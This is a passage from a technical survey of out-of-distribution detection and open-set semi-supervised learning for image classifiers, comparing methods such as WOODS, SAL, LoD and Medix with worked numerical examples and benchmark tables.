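where sim is the cosine similarity, T is a temperature, and Φ is 1 for a photograph that passes both tests and 0 otherwise. Suppose a fox has a similarity of 0.6 to dogs and 0.2 to cats, with T = 0.5. If Φ = 0, the fox moves away from a weighted average of the two prototypes, with a weight of 69% on dogs. If Φ were 1, it would move towards dogs. A wrongly doubted cat also gets pushed away, but it can return if the network later becomes confident about it.

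One of their ablations is direct evidence that self-training can damage a detector. With 80 known CIFAR-100 classes and 25 labels per class, SkipAlign without the new loss on the pool had an AUROC of 0.80. When Choi and colleagues instead gave the one-vs-all heads confident pool photographs as extra positive examples, AUROC fell to 0.70 and accuracy from 67.2% to 64.4%. They attribute this to label noise but don't report how many of the extra examples were mislabelled.

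Skipping itself adds little in that setting, where the full method reached 0.81 and accuracy stayed at 67.2%. The detector's output matters more on CIFAR-10, where admitting photographs on the classifier's confidence alone gave an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.94 with a detector threshold of 0.5. A detector with its own weights was therefore useful even with 150 labels.

SkipAlign also addresses unrepresentative labelled examples, by mixing unlabelled photographs with confident predictions into the prototypes. Adding a moderate share of these photographs slightly improved both accuracy and detection, but a large share introduced wrong pseudo-labels. The method still has trouble with outliers that closely resemble known classes, such as LSUN scenes when the known classes come from CIFAR-100.

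### Outliers that were not in the pool

SSB and SCOMatch, like ProSub, can overfit the outliers in the unlabelled pool rather than the labels. On CIFAR-10 with 25 labels per class, SSB's AUROC was 0.99 for outlier classes in the pool and 0.92 for new ones. On CIFAR-100 with 80 known classes, the values were 0.90 and 0.73. Fan and colleagues call this gap overfitting and list it among SSB's limitations.

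SCOMatch appears to degrade more. Choi and colleagues reran it with 25 labels per class and averaged its AUROC over the outliers in the unlabelled pool and several datasets not used in training.

| ID/OOD classes | SCOMatch, pool outliers only (Wang and colleagues) | SCOMatch, average | SSB, average | SkipAlign, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 6/4 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 55/45 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
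| CIFAR-100 80/20 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

SCOMatch learns a single OOD class that covers the region of feature space where foxes and horses lie. If a badger or a picture of random noise falls outside that region, SCOMatch has to assign it to a known class. Wang and colleagues consider only outliers from the same domain as the known classes and leave others, such as cartoon drawings, for later work. The reruns may also understate how well rival methods perform. When Choi and colleagues reran SSB on CIFAR-10, it reached 84.5% accuracy, seven points below the published figure.

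### Known classes of unequal size

All these benchmarks give every known class the same number of labels and roughly equal numbers of pool photographs. Real pools are rarely this balanced. Fan and colleagues expect SSB to confuse rare known classes with outliers, and part of that difficulty would remain even with a perfect detector. Suppose a pool holds 4,900 cats, 100 dogs and 5,000 foxes. If a photograph is ten times as likely under the dog density as under the fox density, Bayes' rule gives odds of 100 × 10 to 5,000, or 1 to 5, that it is a dog. This is a probability of 17%, so a cut-off at 0.5 would reject the photograph.

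Kong and colleagues tested several methods on Semi-iNat, a collection of nature photographs with 810 known classes of unequal size, an average of about 12 labels per class, and 313,000 unlabelled images. When trained from scratch, OpenMatch reached 12.2% accuracy, almost the same as the 12.1% from training on labelled images alone. FixMatch reached 13.9%, and Kong and colleagues' own method reached 17.7%. SimMatch, an ordinary semi-supervised method without outlier detection, reached 17.0%. With a self-supervised starting point, their method reached 22.9% and SimMatch 22.2%, the same 0.7-point gap. The test measures only accuracy on known classes, and Semi-iNat combines unequal class sizes with a shift in image style and many unknown species, so we can't tell from these results how much of OpenMatch's failure comes from the imbalance.

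## WOODS, SAL and later methods for data collected in deployment

A company that already runs an animal classifier has thousands of labelled cats and dogs rather than forty, a network that classifies them well, and a pool that grows with every photograph its users upload. It lacks only a way to flag the foxes. Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh and colleagues (2022) proposed WOODS for this setting in *Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats*. They split each CIFAR training set into 25,000 labelled images and 25,000 others to mix with outliers, so the pool holds about one ID image for each labelled one, compared with 125 in the running example.

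WOODS and its successors do not compute a posterior for the indicator. They look for a decision rule that works without one.

### A limit on false alarms

WOODS trains a detector and a classifier together by solving a constrained problem:

- Minimise the fraction of the pool that the detector calls ID.
- Keep the fraction of labelled ID samples that it calls OOD at or below α.
- Keep the classification loss on the labelled samples at or below τ.

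In the experiments, α is 0.05 and τ is twice the loss of the classifier that training starts from.

No individual photograph needs an OOD label, because the mixture model splits the accepted part of the pool in two:

fraction of pool accepted = π × (fraction of ID accepted) + (1 − π) × (fraction of OOD accepted)

Suppose two detectors each accept 95% of cats and dogs. In a pool of 10,000 photographs, half of them ID, each detector accepts 4,750 ID photographs. If the first accepts 6,000 photographs in all and the second accepts 5,000, they accept 1,250 and 250 outliers respectively. The second is better, and we can tell this from the totals alone, whatever π is. However, the objective also rewards rejecting ID photographs, so the best solution rejects the full 5% of them that it is allowed to, even when a perfect detector exists.

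Blanchard and colleagues had already shown that labelled ID samples can be used to set a threshold without knowing π. WOODS applies that idea to neural networks and adds the classification constraint. Because the user chooses α, the detector can be chosen without irreducibility or another assumption that identifies π, but knowing how good the detector is still requires irreducibility. If the ID share were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the second detector would accept 2,850 ID photographs and 2,150 of the 7,000 outliers, so it would miss 31% of the outliers instead of 5%.

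WOODS assumes that the pool's ID photographs follow the same distribution as the labelled ones. If all the labelled cats are tabbies, the detector can reject every Siamese cat in the pool without breaking the constraint, and doing so improves the objective. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) describes SCONE, an extension that adds a margin to stop the detector from rejecting ID images whose appearance has changed.

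### Training with energies and penalties

A count of accepted photographs has no useful gradient, so WOODS replaces each yes-or-no decision with a sigmoid of the photograph's energy. The energy comes from the classifier's raw class scores f_1 to f_K, before it converts them to probabilities:

E(x) = −log Σ exp f_j(x)

A photograph of a cat with scores of 6 for cat and 1 for dog has an energy of about −6. A photograph of a fox with scores of −2 and −2.5 has an energy of about 1.5. The detector accepts photographs with negative energy, and its only additional trained parameter is the slope of the sigmoid. A variant called WOODS-alt instead uses a separate head with 300 hidden units, which has about 39,000 weights when applied to this network's 128 features.

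To enforce the constraints, WOODS uses the augmented Lagrangian method, which adds a penalty for each one. Let c be the amount by which the false-alarm loss exceeds α. While λ + βc is positive, the penalty is

λc + βc²/2

and its gradient gives the false-alarm loss a weight of λ + βc, compared with a weight of 1 for the pool. If the loss is 0.15 and α is 0.05, then c = 0.10, and with λ = 1 and β = 2 the weight is 1.2. After each epoch, λ moves in proportion to c. If c is still above a tolerance of 0.05, WOODS also multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5. The tolerance is as large as α itself, so β stops growing once the false-alarm loss is below 0.10.

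### What forty labels do to the constraint

With forty labelled photographs, a 5% limit allows at most two false alarms. A detector fixed in advance that rejects 10% of all cats and dogs, twice the limit, has a 22% chance of passing. With 25,000 labelled photographs, the standard error of the measured false-alarm rate is only 0.14 percentage points.

Training makes this worse because the network can fit the photographs used to test it. A network that memorises those forty photographs and rejects the entire pool satisfies both constraints and reduces the objective to zero, its minimum. The unbiased risk estimator failed because it allowed the same solution, so replacing the subtracted risk with a constraint still leaves training free to favour memorisation.

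Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove error bounds for the version with sigmoid losses and two known classes. The false-alarm loss can exceed α by a term that shrinks with more labels. The OOD loss can exceed its optimum by a term that shrinks as either sample grows but increases as 1/(1 − π), so rare outliers make the problem harder. At 95% confidence, the part of the labelled-sample term due to sampling alone is 0.49 for 40 labels and 0.02 for 25,000, before multiplication by unspecified constants.

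The other part measures how well the network can fit random labels, and they concede that it is trivial for deep networks. They expect weight decay, the classification task and gentle fine-tuning from a trained classifier to limit memorisation, but they do not test this by reducing the number of labels.

### Results when the pool matches the test

The usual measure for these methods is FPR95, the percentage of OOD samples that the detector accepts at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID samples. Lower is better. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and 10% contamination, WOODS averaged 11.5% over five outlier datasets and WOODS-alt averaged 7.8%. Outlier exposure, which treated the whole pool as outliers, scored 18.9%, and the best detector trained without a pool scored 59.6%. The classifier lost about one point of accuracy. WOODS-alt, whose detector has far more weights of its own, did better than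 WOODS here, though training used 25,000 labels.

Much of this success depends on the test outliers being of the same kind as those in the pool. When SVHN house numbers made up 10% of the pool, WOODS wrongly accepted 0.5% of new house numbers. When random web images made up the 10% instead, it wrongly accepted 71.7% of new house numbers, compared with 85.8% for the energy score, which used no pool. WOODS-alt has no useful score to fall back on, and Katz-Samuels and colleagues found that it did worse than WOODS on unfamiliar outliers in some experiments.

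WOODS has the largest advantage over outlier exposure when outliers are rare. On the random web images, WOODS had an FPR95 of 62.5% at 5% contamination, compared with 75.3% for outlier exposure. When the pool held only outliers, WOODS had 45.6% and outlier exposure had 44.3%. The constraint therefore helps mainly with the ID images in the pool. The researchers tuned WOODS on a validation set that included known outliers, which a company without OOD labels would not have.

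### SAL: selecting outliers by their gradients

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL, a method that first selects likely outliers from the unlabelled pool and then trains a detector on them.

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID data, and average the gradient of its loss over those samples. This average is the reference gradient.
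2. For each pool sample, take the classifier's predicted class as its label, compute the gradient of the loss, and subtract the reference.
3. Find the direction along which the squared projections of these gradients have the largest sum. This is the top singular vector of the matrix that holds the gradients.
4. Score each pool sample by its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Set the threshold so that, say, 95% of the labelled ID samples score below it, and select every pool sample above it.
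6. Train a detector to separate the labelled samples from the selected ones, while continuing to train the classifier.

Suppose the network has only two weights. After subtraction, a cat has the gradient (0.1, 0.2), a dog (−0.2, 0.1), a fox (2.0, 0.5) and a rabbit (−1.8, −0.6). The top singular vector is about (0.96, 0.28), and the scores are 0.02, 0.03, 4.2 and 3.6. The fox and the rabbit largely determine the direction because their gradients are long. SAL squares the projections, so it can select both even though their gradients point in opposite directions.

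This test can miss an out-of-distribution sample if the classifier confidently assigns it to a known class. With two classes, the gradient for the classifier's last layer is proportional to one minus the probability of the predicted class. If the classifier calls one fox a dog with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.97, these factors are 0.4 and 0.03. If the two foxes have the same features, the second fox's gradient is thirteen times smaller and its squared projection almost 180 times smaller.

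### SAL's two error bounds

The first bound limits both the fraction of OOD samples that SAL misses and the fraction of ID samples that it selects by mistake. With enough labelled and unlabelled data, only a small bias remains, proportional to the optimal ID risk, which is the lowest expected classification loss that the network could reach on ID data.

This requires a smooth loss, meaning one whose gradient cannot change abruptly as the weights change. The loss gradients on the pool must also differ enough from those on the ID data. If β₁ measures the smoothness and ζ measures the difference, the condition amounts to ζ² > 8β₁ × (optimal ID risk). For example, with β₁ = 1 and a risk of 0.01, ζ must exceed about 0.28.

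Under the second bound, the detector's error on new samples cannot greatly exceed the risk of the best available detector if the selection errors are small and new outliers come from the same distribution as those in the pool.

The condition on ζ serves the same purpose as irreducibility in mixture proportion estimation. Irreducibility is a property of the two densities, but this condition depends on the gradients of a particular classifier, so a poor classifier can violate it even when foxes and dogs look quite different. The condition should also be harder to meet when outliers are rarer, because the pool then resembles the ID data more closely.

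Setting the threshold requires neither π nor OOD labels, but π still affects how pure the selection is. If a pool of 10,000 samples has 10% contamination and SAL selects 5% of the ID samples, the selection contains 450 ID samples and at most 1,000 outliers. At least 31% of the selection is therefore ID. At 1% contamination, at least 83% of it would be ID.

With few labels, the threshold becomes unreliable. For forty labelled photographs, it depends on the two or three highest scores. Even if the classifier had never trained on these photographs, the share of new ID photographs above the threshold would average about 7%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points. In SAL the classifier does train on them, and once it has memorised them, their gradients are close to zero and so is the threshold. SAL would then select nearly the whole pool, and its detector would again be separating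 the labelled set from the pool.

On CIFAR-100 with 10% contamination, SAL had an average FPR95 of 1.88%, compared with 7.80% for WOODS-alt. Almost 90% of this difference comes from Places365, a set of scene photographs, on which SAL's FPR95 was 3.5% and WOODS-alt's was 29.6%. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (Du, 2025) applies the approach to language models, where the unlabelled mixture consists of truthful and hallucinated answers.

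### LoD: giving the whole pool one label

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) object in *LoD* that a classifier trained only on ID data tends to fit outliers into the known classes, and that SAL needs a threshold. They label the entire pool as one extra class and train a classifier on it together with the labelled data. This label is right for foxes but wrong for unlabelled cats, whose loss stays higher because the label conflicts with that of the labelled cats. LoD averages each pool sample's loss over 100 epochs and splits the averages into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. The lower-loss group supplies the outliers for a detector trained as in SAL.

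LoD compares the labelled set with the pool, a comparison that Blanchard and colleagues analysed, so an ideal classifier's loss ranks photographs by p(x)/p_in(x). If the two sets have equal total weight, as in the printed objective, and half the pool is out-of-distribution, the loss is 1.10 for a clear cat and 0 for a clear fox.

K-means still uses a threshold but chooses it automatically. With one number for each sample, two-group K-means has the same objective as Otsu's method, so it too can misplace the boundary when the groups differ in spread. LoD therefore relies on the two groups of losses being well separated.

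The supporting theory covers a linear classifier on two tight Gaussian clusters in which fewer than half the labels are wrong. It also relies on the classifier learning correct labels before it memorises wrong ones. Geng and colleagues draw three labelled images for every pool image in a batch, and LoD kept improving up to 500 epochs. A flexible network could memorise forty labelled photographs and assign everything else to the extra class. The losses on foxes and unlabelled cats would then both approach zero.

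Geng and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-100 with outliers from other datasets, and on harder pools whose ID and OOD classes come from the same or similar datasets. The table gives average FPR95.

| Outliers and contamination | Outlier exposure | WOODS | SAL | LoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other datasets, 10% | 18.89 | 7.80 | 1.88 | 1.63 |
| Other datasets, 50% | 14.26 | 6.74 | 1.40 | 1.05 |
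| Other datasets, 90% | 7.10 | 3.64 | 1.75 | 0.65 |
| Harder pools, 10% | 36.69 | 37.86 | 19.18 | 13.41 |
| Harder pools, 50% | 25.95 | 28.42 | 19.16 | 12.94 |
| Harder pools, 90% | 20.09 | 25.58 | 19.39 | 12.59 |

On the easy pools, SAL and LoD are nearly indistinguishable at 10% contamination. The gap is wider on the harder pools, and at 10% contamination it is largest on CIFAR-10, where SAL has an FPR95 of 13.0% and LoD 2.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, both accept almost half the outliers. Averaged over the harder pools, WOODS does worse than outlier exposure at all three contamination levels, although it does better on Tiny ImageNet at 10% and 50%. Its advantage therefore does not reliably extend to outliers that resemble the known classes. Geng and colleagues ran the rival methods on these pools using the published code.

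### Medix: comparing medians

*Medix* (Abbas, Falahati and colleagues, 2025) keeps SAL's gradients but selects samples by their effect on a median. It takes the median of each gradient coordinate over the pool and measures the distance from this vector of medians to the average ID gradient. It then calculates how much removing each sample alone would reduce this distance, and removes the k samples with the largest effect. It repeats this until further removals make little difference.

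Suppose the average ID gradient is 0 in one coordinate, and five pool photographs have values of −0.1, 0, 0.2, 2 and 3. The median is 0.2, and removing the photograph at either 2 or 3 lowers it to 0.1. The median is robust because it does not depend on how far away an outlier lies, but for the same reason one coordinate gives little information about which sample to remove. Medix relies on outliers falling on the wrong side in many coordinates at once.

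The theory assumes that OOD gradients have few extreme values and a different mean from ID gradients, rather than making an assumption about π. It covers an ideal filter that already knows how many ID samples to keep, not the greedy procedure Medix runs. The bound on wrongly discarded ID samples includes the term (1 − π)/π, and the bound on missed outliers includes π/[2(1 − π)]. For a half-and-half pool, these terms are 1 and 0.5, so the first bound does not rule out discarding every ID sample. At 10% contamination (π = 0.9), the second term is 4.5, which makes the second bound uninformative because the fraction of missed outliers cannot exceed 1.

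The number k partly serves as a contamination rate. Abbas and colleagues chose it from 4,000, 7,000, 10,000 and 20,000 to maximise OOD performance, and measuring that performance requires known outliers. Each round removes k samples, so a large k can mostly determine how many samples Medix selects. More labels make the average ID gradient more precise, but they do not help to choose k.

At 50% contamination, Medix had an average FPR95 of 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and 5.42% on CIFAR-100, compared with 3.40% and 6.74% for WOODS. The main tables leave out SAL, but Geng and colleagues report 1.40% for SAL and 1.05% for LoD on the same CIFAR-100 task. Their figures for WOODS match those above, so Medix appears to be weaker than both SAL and LoD on this task. Abbas and colleagues point out that Medix has the practical advantage of working on a randomly mixed pool, while WOODS and SAL assume a fixed ratio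 of ID to OOD samples in every batch.

### A test on apple leaves

Shah tested WOODS outside the usual benchmarks, on photographs of apple leaves that were either healthy or had one of four diseases. The classifier started from ImageNet weights and was trained on 8,527 labelled leaf photographs. WOODS was also given an unlabelled mixture of 1,505 other leaf photographs and 1,600 images from ImageNet-O, which contains objects that image classifiers tend to misjudge. Outlier exposure and two other methods were given the same 1,600 images, labelled as outliers. The test outliers were images of cars, textures and flowers, none of which came from the training sets.

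The table gives AUROC for each kind of outlier, then balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the five classes.

| Method | Outliers in training | Cars | Textures | Flowers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier confidence | none | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 | 93.4 |
| Energy, no retraining | none | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 | 93.4 |
| Separate yes-or-no output per class | none | 0.751 | 0.844 | 0.794 | 94.2 |
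| WOODS | unmarked, in the pool | 0.777 | 0.874 | 0.762 | 91.6 |
| Outlier exposure | marked | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 | 93.6 |
| Energy fine-tuning | marked | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 | 92.3 |
| Extra OOD class | marked | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 94.4 |

WOODS did much better than the original classifier but only slightly better than using separate outputs for each class, a method that needs no pool and beat WOODS on flowers. Comparing WOODS with the last three rows is less fair, because those methods were trained on images marked as outliers. Shah treats the extra OOD class as an upper bound for this reason, although outlier exposure and energy fine-tuning used the same marked images.

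WOODS was also the hardest method to train. With α at 0.05 and a step size of 0.1 for λ, the penalty weight β for false alarms rose above 20, validation accuracy fell by 20%, and the energies of ID leaves rose from −8 towards zero. Shah reduced the step size to 0.001, raised α to 0.1 and capped β at 5.

Shah attributes this to λ overshooting and repeatedly triggering increases in β until the pool loss dominated. That is hard to reconcile with the original formula, where a larger β gives more weight to the labelled ID leaves and should lower their energies. A shortage of labels is an unlikely cause, since with 8,527 labels the standard error of a 5% false-alarm rate is only about 0.24 percentage points.
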